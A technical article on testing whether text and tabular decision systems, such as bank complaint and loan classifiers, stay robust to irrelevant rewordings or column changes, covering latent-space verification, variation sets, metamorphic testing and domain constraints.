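# Semantic robustness testing for text and tabular decision systems without a generative latent space

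## What semantic robustness means and what image generators supply

A decision system is a model that maps a text or a table row to one of a few outcomes, such as approving or refusing a loan. It is semantically robust if its output stays the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter, and changes properly when the input changes in ways that should. Suppose two invented customers complain to a bank. One writes, "On 3 March you charged me a $35 overdraft fee although my account was in credit. I request a refund." The other writes, "u took 35 dollars off me march 3 for an overdraft, i had money in there, want it back." The date, amount, allegation and request are the same, so a system that refunds only one of them has responded to the writing style. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, found that three automated systems gave different monetary decisions to two style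 versions of the same complaint 2.6 to 6.3% of the time.

Researchers who study image classifiers have come closest to proving that such failures do not occur. They rely on a generative model, which supplies a continuous space of meaningful changes to a picture. Text and table rows have no comparable space.

### Definitions

Write f for the decision system and x for an input. A variation of x is a changed version x′ for which one can state the right response in advance. The variation set V(x) contains all the variations that a test or proof should cover. The expected response R(x, x′) is the set of outcomes that are acceptable at x′, given the outcome at x. The system is semantically robust at x if

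f(x′) ∈ R(x, x′) for every x′ in V(x).

For a reworded complaint, R, the set of acceptable outcomes, contains only f(x), the outcome for the original text. If a loan applicant's income rises and nothing else changes, R might contain every outcome at least as favourable as f(x), so that a refusal may become an approval but an approval may not become a refusal. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, state the special case in which the output must not change, meaning that f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ that a given transformation can produce from x up to a maximum strength, for instance every rotation up to 30°. This condition does not require f(x) to be correct, so a system that refuses every applicant satisfies it.

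Two numbers describe performance over many inputs. The flip rate is the share of variations under which the decision differs from the decision on the original input. Worst-case robustness is the share of inputs for which the decision is correct and no variation in the set changes it. A system can have a low flip rate and still have low worst-case robustness. Suppose it decides 100 complaints correctly, each complaint has 40 rewordings, and exactly one rewording of each flips the decision. The flip rate is then 2.5% and the worst-case robustness is zero.

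A test runs the system on some members of V(x). It can find a failure, but it can rule failures out only if it covers the whole set. A certificate is a proof, or a statement at a fixed confidence level, that no variation in a stated set changes the output. A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, is sound if it never declares a system robust on a set where it is not. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the system is robust. Most practical verifiers for neural networks are sound but incomplete. They enclose the network's possible outputs in a larger, simpler set and return "unknown" when that set crosses the decision boundary, even though the network may be robust. Complete verification is possible because neural networks generally contain no loops, but according to Yuan and colleagues, the computation it needs is usually exponential in the network's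 width.

### From one photograph to a path of photographs

A generative model learns from images how to turn points in a low-dimensional latent space into new images. An autoencoder has a decoder that does this and an encoder that maps images back to latent points. Moving a latent point in certain directions changes a feature of the image that a person can name, such as hair colour or head angle.

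Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) used this in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* to check whether a face classifier's answers depend on which way the head is facing. They encode a photograph and its mirror image as two latent points, e₁ and e₂, and consider every point on the segment between them, e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁) with α between 0 and 1. Points in the middle decode to images of the head at intermediate angles that are not in the original photographs. These decoded images are V(x). Their verifier, ApproxLine, treats the decoder and the classifier as one network, propagates the entire segment through it layer by layer, and bounds the output.

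The layers consist of linear maps and units called ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network turns a straight segment into a chain of straight segments, with a new bend wherever a unit switches on or off. One can compute this chain exactly, but the number of pieces may grow exponentially with the number of layers. ApproxLine therefore replaces runs of short neighbouring pieces with boxes. Each box specifies a range of values for each unit and contains every piece in its run. Because the boxes also contain points that are not on the chain, the method remains sound but is no longer complete.

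In a small example from the same paper, the decoder turns the latent segment into a chain in the plane through (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). Its four pieces carry 20, 20, 20 and 40% of the original segment. The ReLUs split two of the pieces in half, making six. ApproxLine puts the first five into one box with corners (0, 2) and (1, 4.5), which carries 60% of the weight. The last layer gives the correct class the higher of two scores everywhere in the box, but the remaining piece contains a point where the correct class scores 2.75 and the other scores 3. At least 60% of the path therefore keeps its class. Because ApproxLine still represents the last piece exactly, it can also cut that piece where the scores are equal, which raises the bound to about 97%.

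These bounds are probabilistic in that they concern the share of the path that keeps the right answer, but they hold with certainty, whereas sampling would give only an estimate. If every region at the end lies on the correct side, the result is a deterministic certificate for the whole path. For one face and its mirror image, Mirman and colleagues proved that 32 of the 40 attributes their detector recognises stay fixed at every point on the path between them. When they added a moustache to a face, they proved that 30 attributes were unaffected, and for "no beard" they bounded the share of the path with the right answer between 0.83522 and 0.83528.

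Older verifiers could not do this because they mostly enclose the inputs in a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its members. A convex set that contains a left-facing and a right-facing head also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, a double image, and the proof has to hold for that too. In a comparison on handwritten digits, two precise convex methods proved nothing. The same problem arises with text.

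Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021) renamed the tool GenProve when they published it in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models*, and kept both kinds of guarantee. GenProve's weakness is its choice of path, because the line between two encodings can pass through heads that differ in more than angle. Yuan and colleagues point out that the faces along the line may change gender, and that a path from an image to its 30° rotation may run through a 90° rotation. Their framework, GCERT, tries to give the latent space two properties that rule this out.

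Independence means that each direction changes one thing. GCERT looks at the generator's Jacobian, the matrix that records how the image responds to a small step in each latent coordinate. It filters out directions that produce only noise and extracts mutually orthogonal directions from the rest. On high-resolution faces this gives about 35 usable directions. Continuity means that the image changes at a controlled pace. For some constant C, any two latent points z and z′ must satisfy

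(1/C) · d(z, z′) ≤ D(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C · d(z, z′),

where G is the generator, d is distance in the latent space and D is the difference in meaning between two images. The right-hand inequality forbids sudden jumps. The left-hand one forbids steps that change nothing. An extra term in the training loss pushes the generator towards this condition.

V(x) is then the set of images along a segment that starts at the encoding of x and runs in one chosen direction. Complete verification is practical because the input is a line rather than a high-dimensional region. Computation time is polynomial for a fixed number of layers, and the largest digit classifiers that Yuan and colleagues tried took under four seconds per image. A small fully connected network tolerated rotations of 41.1° on average before its prediction changed, and a deeper network trained on transformed digits tolerated 90°. Yuan and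 colleagues also computed GenProve-style bounds for a face-recognition network. Its prediction stayed the same on at least 97.6% of the path when the head turned, but on only 60.3 to 69.7% when the eyes closed or glasses were added.

### What such a proof covers

GenProve soundly bounds the classifier's behaviour on the images that the decoder produces along a path, and GCERT can verify that behaviour completely. Neither result extends to images that the generator cannot produce. Yuan and colleagues accept that GCERT cannot certify a change missing from the generator's training data, and they recommend further training on the missing images. Their claim that the segment contains every intended variation and nothing else also depends on independence and continuity holding throughout. They tested continuity on samples of 10,000 points and every check passed, but under the definitions above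 this does not certify continuity.

Hanspal and Lomuscio describe the gap more bluntly in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (an LVM, or latent variable model, is a generative model of this kind). The latent set may contain points that match no intended variation, and it may omit real variations. The decoder may fail to draw the attribute being tested. If it cannot draw glasses, the classifier will appear robust to glasses and pass verification. Verifying through a decoder also takes a lot of computation. Hanspal and Lomuscio instead attach an invertible encoder to the classifier's intermediate features, so the verifier can map the latent set back to those features and then through the last few layers without using a decoder.

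On 100 head-turning queries for a small gender classifier, the older design with a deep decoder proved none and left 58 undecided. The new design proved between 88 and 99, depending on where the encoder was attached, and left none undecided. Most of these queries concern segments. For boxes around an encoding, which come closer to covering all the usual variations of a picture, robustness could be proved only at a very small size and for fewer than a tenth of the queries. The paper acknowledges that the first problem, the fit between the latent set and the intended variations, remains, and it offers measurements of that fit instead of a guarantee.

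Two other papers describe ways for people to check the generator on which these tests depend. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) presents AuditAI, in which the classifier and generator share a latent space and each requirement is a unit test that checks whether the output behaves as specified under a bounded latent change. In a human study, participants could not tell generated images from real ones for variations up to 62% of the nominal values, which gives some idea of how large a change can be before the images stop looking real. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that a failed proof yields a counterexample, which a person can inspect to judge whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) still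 uses the approach for vehicle controllers, applying it to brightness and motion blur with a separate autoencoder for each.

Changing brightness doesn't require a generator, though, because it only means adding the same number to every pixel. Rotation has a formula too. With a formula, V(x) contains transformed copies of the actual photograph, so it doesn't depend on what a generator can draw. *TSS* (2020), short for transformation-specific smoothing, reports certificates on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, for 87.0% of images under brightness changes of up to 40% and for 70.6% under rotations of up to 10°. These certificates come from randomised smoothing, a vote over many randomly altered copies, and hold at a high confidence level. The method can't be used for changes that have no formula, such as turning a head or closing an eye.

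### Why text and table rows have no such path

The head-turning proof needs a path that a verifier can treat as a geometric object, and every point on it must be a plausible input with a known correct response. Text doesn't provide such a path because it is discrete. For example, no sentence lies halfway between "the bank charged me twice" and "the bank billed me twice". A language model represents each word by a vector, called its embedding, and the midpoint of two embeddings is also a vector, but it usually doesn't correspond to any word. This mismatch between regions of vectors and actual sentences is called the embedding gap. The ghostly double image was the same problem, but for images the generator offered a way round it.

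Averaging two table rows can produce an invalid row, even though many columns are numbers. Some columns are categories, and there is no valid value halfway between homeowner and tenant. Real rows also obey domain constraints, and averaging preserves only some of them. If neither of two applicants has more open accounts than total accounts, neither does their midpoint. But if one applicant earns 20,000 and owes 10,000, a debt-to-income ratio of 0.5, and another earns 80,000 and owes 8,000, a ratio of 0.1, their midpoint has income 50,000, debt 9,000 and a recorded ratio of 0.3, when the true ratio for those figures is 0.18.

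Repairing the ratio would not help much. The repaired row describes a third applicant with different merits, and nobody can say in advance whether that person should receive the same decision. Most differences between two loan applicants are relevant to the loan decision, whereas head angle is irrelevant to whether someone is bald. The exception is changing a single numeric column while holding everything else fixed. If no other column depends on it, every value in an interval may well give a valid row with a known expected response.

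Generators for text and tables exist, but one that outputs actual text cannot meet Yuan and colleagues' continuity condition. They say that a text generator should extend GCERT to text, because the procedure does not depend on how the generator works, but they ran their experiments on images. Texts up to a given length form a finite set, so on any scale of difference two distinct texts differ by at least some smallest amount m. By the right-hand inequality, two different latent points closer together than m/C decode to texts less than m apart, which must be the same text. The left-hand inequality requires those points to decode to different texts, so the generator cannot satisfy both inequalities.

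Digital images also form a finite set, but rounding a pixel from 127.4 to 127 makes no noticeable difference, whereas rounding a vector to the nearest word can change the meaning of a sentence. A decoder that outputs blends of words would restore continuity, but the points on the path would no longer be texts.

A language model can still paraphrase a complaint in any number of fluent ways, but it does not supply a small continuous region in which every point is a valid input of known meaning. A tabular generator has much the same limitation. It may produce believable rows, but a step in its latent space leads to a different believable applicant, and no direction is labeled as irrelevant to credit.

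### Three substitutes for a latent space

Researchers build V(x) for text and tables in other ways. The most transparent is an explicit list or rule specifying which synonyms may replace each word, or which columns may change and how. Such sets grow quickly. If ten words in a sentence each have four permitted replacements, the sentence has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, versions. Still, the set is exactly defined, so a verifier can aim to cover all of it, and the quality of the resulting certificate depends on the quality of the list or rule.

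Defining V(x) by a distance and a budget takes less manual work. V(x) then contains every input within k steps of x, where a step might be one replaced word or a fixed change in a numeric column. Systems are easy to compare by their certified radius, the largest number or size of changes for which a certificate holds at x. But distance does not measure changes in meaning. If the budget allows one added word, that word can be "not", which may well change the right decision.

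The remaining option is a sampler, a procedure that draws variations at random, such as the language models that rewrote the complaints in Priest's audit. It produces rewordings that no synonym list contains, but the set of variations no longer has exact boundaries, so the results are estimates. If 300 independent draws produce no flip, we can be 95% confident that the flip rate under that sampler is below about 1%. A complaint that passes this test may still have a rare wording that would lead the system to deny the refund.

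## Defining which rewordings of a text should leave the decision unchanged

Before building any variation set, a tester has to judge which parts of a text the decision may depend on. No algorithm can determine this, because it is a judgement about the decision itself. The tester then writes a specification that lists the facts that may affect the outcome, what must not affect it, and the expected response to each kind of change.

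### Writing the specification

Take the first of the two invented complaints to the bank:

"On 3 March you charged me a $35 overdraft fee although my account was in credit. I request a refund."

Suppose the system chooses among the three remedies in Priest's audit: no action (tier 0), a non-monetary correction such as fixing a process (tier 1), or money back (tier 2). The protected facts are the date, the amount, the kind of fee, the allegation that the account was in credit at the time, and the request for a refund. The customer doesn't mention a bank statement or any further loss, so a rewording that adds either one also changes the facts. Priest's instructions to the language models that reworded real complaints were similar. The models had to keep all amounts, dates, names and allegations, add or remove no claim about bank errors, and leave the requested remedy unchanged.

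A tester would normally list spelling, tone, layout, dialect and sentence order as features that must not affect the decision. Priest sorted textual features into three groups before running the main tests. Delivery, such as vocabulary, grammar and politeness, is irrelevant to the remedy. Structure, such as coherence and chronology, matters only for procedure. Content, such as the evidence cited and the severity of the harm, is relevant.

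Changes in tone or sentence order may justify a different decision. Distress can indicate a vulnerable customer, and Priest notes that some regulators expect firms to recognise this. A bank might therefore let tone affect how quickly it answers a complaint but not how much it refunds, and the specification should state which of the two outputs it covers. The two sentences of the example can be swapped safely. But if a customer writes, "I closed the account. You charged me a fee," the bank can tell only from the order that the fee came after the closure. Shuffling sentences is safe only when the text gives dates or otherwise makes the sequence of events clear.

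For the example complaint, the specification might read as follows.

| Change to the complaint | Expected response |
|---|---|
| Misspelled words, missing capitals, extra line breaks | Same tier |
| Plainer words, slang, dialect or a ruder tone | Same tier |
| The request for a refund comes first | Same tier |
| The customer cites a statement showing the account in credit | Same tier or higher |
| The customer admits that the account was overdrawn | Same tier or lower |
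| The fee is $350 instead of $35 | Same tier or higher |

### Expected responses when nobody knows the right answer

None of these entries says which tier the original complaint deserves. Software testers call the lack of a known correct output the oracle problem, and metamorphic testing is a standard way round it. According to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, the technique checks relations among several related runs of a program instead of comparing each output with a correct one. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication:

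A(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ B(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

A metamorphic relation requires that whenever the inputs satisfy relation A, the outputs satisfy relation B. For rewordings, A holds when x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, and B holds when f(x₁) = f(x₂). With two inputs, A corresponds to the variation set V(x) and B to the expected response R(x, x′), but a metamorphic relation can also link three or more inputs.

Cho and colleagues screened 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated such relations for language tasks, and collected 191 distinct relations from them. Most require the output to stay the same. The next most common kind requires it to change, for instance after someone adds a negation. A few require it to become stronger, for instance when an exclamation mark replaces the full stop in a film review. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes an open-source tool that applies 36 of the 191 relations.

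CheckList, the best-known way of organising such checks for text models, has three types of test (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020, *Beyond Accuracy*). A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. For example, the model must not classify "The food is not poor" as negative. An invariance test changes something irrelevant and requires the same prediction. A directional expectation test changes something relevant and requires the output to move in a stated direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet addressed to an airline must not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

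Only the first type needs labels. The other two work on unlabelled text, which is why Ribeiro and colleagues could apply them to airline tweets. In 2019 and 2020, Google's commercial sentiment service failed 54.2% of the "not poor" cases. Changing a place name changed its prediction on 20.8% of tweets, and adding an insult raised its score by more than 0.1 on 34.6%. In CheckList, testers also list the language skills a task needs, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and try all three types of test on each.

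A system that refuses everyone satisfies any invariance requirement and passes every directional test of the form "same tier or higher". Minimum functionality tests catch it, as do relations that require two outputs to differ. Consistent mistakes are common in practice. In about 27% of the roughly 561,000 test groups that Cho and colleagues ran, the relation held even though the model answered the original input wrongly. In about 11%, the original answer was right but the relation failed, so comparing only that answer with its label would have missed the failure.

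Metamorphic testing works best where a program can produce the changed input exactly. For the function that squares a number, x² must equal (−x)², and any violation is a bug. Paraphrasing has no such exact implementation. When Cho and colleagues applied 36 relations to three language models from 2023 and 2024, the relations failed 18% of the time on average. They read 967 of the violations and found that only 62% were real errors. False alarms arose most often because the edit had changed the text too much or too little. One misspelling rule changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the task. Replacing "tallest building" with "highest building" leaves a question intact, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may justify a higher sentiment score. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language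 Models* (2026) studies whether explanations of a model's predictions, together with a check on meaning, can guide the choice of edits.

### Character edits

Let N(c) be the set of keys next to the letter c on a keyboard. The variation set contains every text that results from replacing at most k letters of x, each with one of its neighbours:

"On 3 March you chsrged me a $35 overdraft fee although my accounr was in credit. I request a refund."

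If x has n letters and each has m permitted replacements, the set contains

C(n,1)·m + C(n,2)·m² + … + C(n,k)·mᵏ

texts besides the original, where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j letters out of n. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, count 2,951 variations of "you 've seen them a million times ." with up to three typos. The sentence has 26 letters, and 26 + 325 + 2,600 is 2,951, so the figure matches one permitted replacement per letter. With four neighbours per letter it would be 171,704. The example complaint has 75 letters and yields 70,375 variations even at one replacement each. A computer can still run all of these.

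Character sets have to exempt digits, because one keystroke can turn "$35" into "$45". They also cover a rather narrow kind of variation. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) points out that a spell checker easily corrects such typos. A bank that runs one before its classifier therefore learns little from this test about how the classifier handles different phrasings of a complaint.

### Synonym lists

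For each word w, let S(w) be a list of the words that may stand in its place, including w itself. The variation set is the product of the lists,

V(x) = S(x₁) × S(x₂) × … × S(xₙ),

which means that every word varies independently of the others. A protected word has only itself on its list. In the example complaint one might allow "billed" for "charged", "charge" for "fee", "though" for "although", "want" or "seek" for "request", and "reimbursement" for "refund". That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 texts, among them "On 3 March you billed me a $35 overdraft charge though my account was in credit. I want a reimbursement."

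If a text has ten replaceable words and each has eight options, including the original, the set contains 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824 texts. A system that makes a thousand decisions a second would need more than twelve days to process them all. If at most three of the ten words may change, the number falls to 43,436.

These lists are weak because they work word by word, and many words have several senses. A thesaurus offers "accused" for "charged" and "praise" for "credit". It may also offer "compensation" for "refund", which seems harmless but changes the remedy requested. Even with a carefully edited list, substitutions that are acceptable separately can change the meaning when combined. In "you mistakenly took my money", replacing "mistakenly" with "wrongly" or "took" with "seized" is tolerable, but if both are replaced, the customer seems to allege that the bank acted deliberately. The product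 set contains all such combinations, and nobody can read a billion texts to remove the bad ones.

### Edit distance with a budget

A simpler definition dispenses with the lists. Let d(x, x′) be the smallest number of words that one must replace, insert or delete to turn x into x′. The variation set is

V(x) = {x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ k}.

Zhang and colleagues count reordering as a fourth basic operation and argue that the four together cover almost all the changes that word-level attacks make. (In terms of d, moving a word costs one deletion and one insertion.)

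With k = 1, the set for the example complaint contains one version with "I kindly request a refund" and another with "although my account was not in credit". The complaint has 20 words that can be replaced and 21 places where a word can be inserted, so with a vocabulary of 30,000 words there are about 1.2 million texts at distance one, most of them nonsense.

If adding "not" changes the right decision, a system that decides both versions correctly cannot be constant over V(x), even at k = 1. A certificate for the whole set would prove that the system ignores the word "not" in this sentence. Edit distance is still useful against an attacker who doesn't care about grammar, such as a spammer trying to get past a filter, and voting methods can produce certificates for it. But when a decision depends on a few words, these certificates don't show whether the system meets the specification. A tester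 can reduce the problem by allowing edits only at positions that don't involve a protected fact, although an inserted word may affect the meaning of distant words.

### Templates with slots

The sets so far start from an existing text. A template t starts from a pattern with m slots, each with its own list of fillers L₁, …, Lₘ:

V = {t(a₁, …, aₘ) : aᵢ ∈ Lᵢ}.

For the bank, the pattern might be "On [date] you charged me a [amount] [kind of fee] although [reason]. I request a refund." Twelve dates, ten amounts, five kinds of fee and six reasons produce 3,600 complaints. If every reason puts the bank clearly at fault, the author can label all of them tier 2 at once, which makes them a minimum functionality test. The same texts can also serve as an invariance test in which only the date varies, if the bank sets no deadline for complaints.

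CheckList relies heavily on templates. To speed up the work, its software uses a language model to suggest fillers, and the user removes the unsuitable ones. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked unaided wrote an average of 7.3 cases per test and found 2.2 bugs that they thought worth fixing. Those who had the list of language skills and the templates wrote 198 cases per test and found 6.2 such bugs. People who had only the list found 5.5, so knowing what to look for seems to account for most of the additional bugs found.

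Templates cover only the sentence patterns that someone thought of, and real complaints tend to be longer and messier. The filler lists also rest on assumptions from other tasks. CheckList tested the sentiment of airline tweets, which doesn't depend on the city named, but changing the city in a complaint to a bank may change which state's law applies.

### Back-translation and paraphrase by language models

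Paraphrases change the whole sentence, and no word list can anticipate them: "My account was in credit on 3 March, yet you took a $35 overdraft fee. Please refund it." One way to produce them is back-translation, in which a program translates a sentence into another language and then back again. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, turned this into a definition of sameness. If P(x′ | x) is the probability that back-translation turns x into x′, the score is

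S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x)),

and x′ counts as equivalent when S(x, x′) is at least some threshold τ. They divide by P(x | x) because raw probabilities are not comparable across sentences. A sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability over all of them, so each scores low. To set the threshold, the researchers asked crowd workers which pairs meant the same, and arrived at τ = 0.0008. A paraphrase can therefore be about 1,250 times less probable than an exact copy and still count.

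The same paper derives search-and-replace rules from these paraphrases. A program compares x with each x′ that changes the model's prediction and proposes the smallest replacement that accounts for the difference, along with versions that include neighbouring words or parts of speech. It discards rules that preserve meaning less than 90% of the time by the score above. For example, "What" → "Which" is discarded because it produces "Which is he doing?", but the version that applies only before a noun is kept. From the remaining rules, the program picks a small set that changes many predictions without much overlap, and a person decides which rules reveal bugs. When tested on a model that answers questions about pictures, the rule "color" → "colour" alone made the model lose 2.2% of its previously correct answers, and four such rules together made it lose more than 10%.

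Each rule gives at most one variation of a text, so a tester can run them all and read the list in a minute. A rule that suits one task may not suit another. One rule for film reviews replaces "is" with "was", which hardly matters when the writer is praising a film. Replacing "was" with "is" in the example complaint would make it a claim that the account is in credit now, without establishing whether it was overdrawn on 3 March.

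Language models have largely replaced back-translation for generating rewordings. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) generated ten candidate rewordings for each of 200 medical questions. Rewordings from language models are fluent but can change the meaning. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) report that the language model Vicuna reworded "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the other party is human. Testers therefore filter generated rewordings before using them.

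### Style and persona rewrites

A style rewrite is a paraphrase in a chosen style. For a list of styles T, the variation set contains every text that the rewriting model might produce from x in a style s from T. The second invented complaint, which begins "u took 35 dollars off me", is the example complaint rewritten in a casual style. Priest's 36 styles combined age, place, education and social status.

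Such sets cover variations that the others mostly miss, because vocabulary, grammar, punctuation and politeness all change together, as they do between real writers. They also let a tester check whether one group of writers does worse than another, which random typos cannot show. Their weakness is that a language model's imitation of an older or poorer writer may be a stereotype. Priest describes the rewrites as stylised representations and warns that the effects on real complainants may differ in size. The audit did not vary dialect, race, gender or English as a second language, so a specification that lists dialect as irrelevant would need further styles, preferably checked against texts by real speakers.

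### Edits that should change the decision

Counterfactual edits change a fact but keep the style. Priest used three: adding a documented bank error with a loss in dollars, recasting the problem as the customer's mistake or as something the customer had agreed to, and multiplying every dollar amount by ten. For the example complaint, the strengthened version x⁺ could add, "Your branch confirmed in writing that the $35 charge was an error." The weakened version x⁻ could read, "On 3 March you charged me a $35 overdraft fee because I had let my account go overdrawn. I request a refund."

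With tiers as numbers, the directional expectation is

f(x⁻) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x⁺).

The stricter requirement f(x⁻) < f(x⁺) rules out a system that always refuses. It is usually better than requiring a change from f(x), because a complaint already at tier 2 cannot rise further. In Priest's audit, all three systems responded between 49 and 387 times more strongly to changed facts than to changed style, so it is hard to explain the small style effects by saying that the systems are insensitive to the complaints' content.

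Changing a fact without changing the style is about as difficult as the reverse. GPT-4o-mini wrote Priest's edits under instructions to leave wording, tone and errors unchanged, but Priest concedes that the edits were not exclusively factual, so some of the measured response may be to wording. The direction in which the decision should move can also be debatable. A bank might reasonably refer a $350 claim to staff when it would refund $35 automatically, and "refer to staff" has no obvious rank among the tiers. The specification has to rank such an outcome or exclude it.

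### Matching the set to a method

The choice of method depends on whether a computer can enumerate the set of allowed rewordings, only sample it, or enclose every member in a region of embedding vectors. A proof can succeed only if that region fits tightly enough. Huang and colleagues build such regions for typos and synonyms, where each replacement affects one known position. An insertion shifts every later word, so the region has to allow for far more variation at each position. For paraphrases, Casadio and colleagues draw a box around the embeddings of sampled rewordings, but the box may miss paraphrases outside the sample.

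| Variation set | Enumerate? | Sample? | Enclose in a region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | Yes, for short texts and a few typos | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym lists | Only if few words vary or the budget is small | Yes | Yes |
| Edit distance | Rarely, even at distance one | Yes, but most samples are nonsense | Only loosely, because insertions shift later words |
| Templates with slots | Usually | Yes | Yes, if fillers have equal length |
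| Replacement rules from paraphrases | Yes | No need | Little need |
| Back-translation and language-model paraphrase | No | Yes | Only the samples |
| Style and persona rewrites | The styles, but not the texts | Yes | Only the samples |
| Counterfactual edits | Yes, if a rule makes them | Yes, if a model writes them | Seldom useful, because the right decision varies |

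## Defining possible changes to a table row and the right response to each

A table row lists its facts in named columns, so a tester doesn't have to pick them out of someone's prose. The tester still has to decide which other rows count as variations of it. For pictures, researchers commonly use a one-line rule that lets every coordinate move by at most a small amount ε:

V(x) = {x′ : |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every coordinate j}.

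### Why the image rule fails

The rule suits pictures because every coordinate measures the same thing, pixel colour, and people can't see a small enough change in it. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) contrasts this with a row that contains a salary, an age and a marital status. With ε = 1, an income may change by a dollar, which is trivial, but a debt-to-income ratio may rise from 0.3 to 1.3, which would put a comfortable borrower in serious financial trouble.

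Rescaling every column to run from 0 to 1 removes the units, but the size of a step then depends on the most extreme row in the data. If incomes run from zero to 2 million, ε = 0.01 allows an income to change by 20,000. If removing the one millionaire lowers the highest income to 200,000, the same ε allows a change of only 2,000.

Categories have no natural distance between them. Kireev and colleagues describe a fraud detector that reads a payment's amount and the device that sent it, and they ask whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible, a question with no sensible answer. Programs usually store a category as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the chosen category. If the largest permitted change, ε, is below 1, no change can reach another category, and the only results are meaningless mixtures of several. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation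 of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that HopSkipJumpAttack, a search method designed for images, made the distribution of values in a category column called State quite unlike the original. A constrained version of the method produced rows consistent with the table's logic.

Some columns can't change at all, and domain constraints tie others together. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) ran projected gradient descent against a neural network that judges loans. This standard image attack repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that increases the classifier's error. It changed the decision for 22.2% of 4,000 loan records, and on network traffic records it changed every decision. None of the altered rows in either test obeyed the domain constraints, so the tests don't show how the systems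 treat rows that could exist.

### Describing each column

The alternative is to record each column's type, its range, whether it can change, how large its measurement error is, and how much money or effort someone would need to change it. For an invented loan application, the record might look like this.

| Column | Type | Range | Can it change? | Measurement error | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
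| Open accounts | Whole number | 0 or more | Yes | One account, if a lender reports late | Some paperwork |
| Annual income | Money | 0 or more | Yes | 50 either way, if rounded to the nearest 100 | $1 per extra $1 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | Computed | 0 or more | Only through debt or income | Follows from debt and income | Follows from debt and income |
| Owns a car | Category | Yes or no | Yes | Rare | $100 |
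| Education | Category | A fixed list | Upwards only | Rare | $1,000 |
| Age | Whole number | 18 or more | Only in a fairness test | None, if the bank checks a document | No price |

The dollar figures for income, car and education come from the cost model that Kireev and colleagues built for a set of home-loan applications. They assume, for example, that an applicant can temporarily transfer a car to another person, and that a fake diploma counts as a change of education.

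For their loan data, Simonetto and colleagues limited each column to the range between its lowest and highest values in the training set. This is easy to automate, but it excludes a genuine applicant who earns more than anyone in the training data, and it permits combinations of extremes that no single person has.

Which columns a test should allow to change depends on its purpose. Simonetto and colleagues treat 19 columns of the loan data as immutable because the lender controls them, which is reasonable for studying what a dishonest applicant could do. A tester who wants to know whether the system discriminates by age has to change the age column, even though no applicant can change it.

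Measurement error depends on how the value got into the table. An income from a payroll system may be exact to the cent, while one that an applicant typed from memory could be off by thousands. The tester therefore needs to know the source of each column. The value of a computed column depends entirely on its inputs, so the program that generates variations should recalculate it whenever an input changes.

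### Rules between columns

Domain constraints have several origins. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a literature review from 2025, lists regulations, business logic and physical limits. The loan data of Simonetto and colleagues contains an arithmetical one. If L is the amount borrowed, R the interest rate per payment period and T the number of payments, the instalment I must satisfy

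I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. A variation that raises the loan to 11,000 and keeps the same rate and term must also raise the instalment to 365.36. Otherwise, the instalment is inconsistent with the rest of the row.

Simonetto and colleagues write all such rules in one small grammar. A rule ω and a numerical expression ψ can take these forms:

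ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ⪰ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

Vertical bars separate the options. A rule may join two rules by "and" (∧) or "or" (∨), compare two expressions, or require a column f to take one of several listed values. The symbol ⪰ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >. An expression may be a constant c, a column f, two expressions combined by one of the four arithmetic operations (⊕), or xᵢ, the original row's value in column i.

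The last option lets a rule refer to the starting point. For an immutable column, the rule is f = xᵢ. In the network data, an attacker can add connections but can't erase those already made, so the rule for the count of connections is f ≥ xᵢ. The grammar has no "if", but one can write "if a > 0 then b > 0" as (a ≤ 0) ∨ (b > 0). It also has no powers, but for a fixed number of payments (1 + R)ᵀ is repeated multiplication, so one can write the instalment rule once for each term the bank offers and join the versions with "or".

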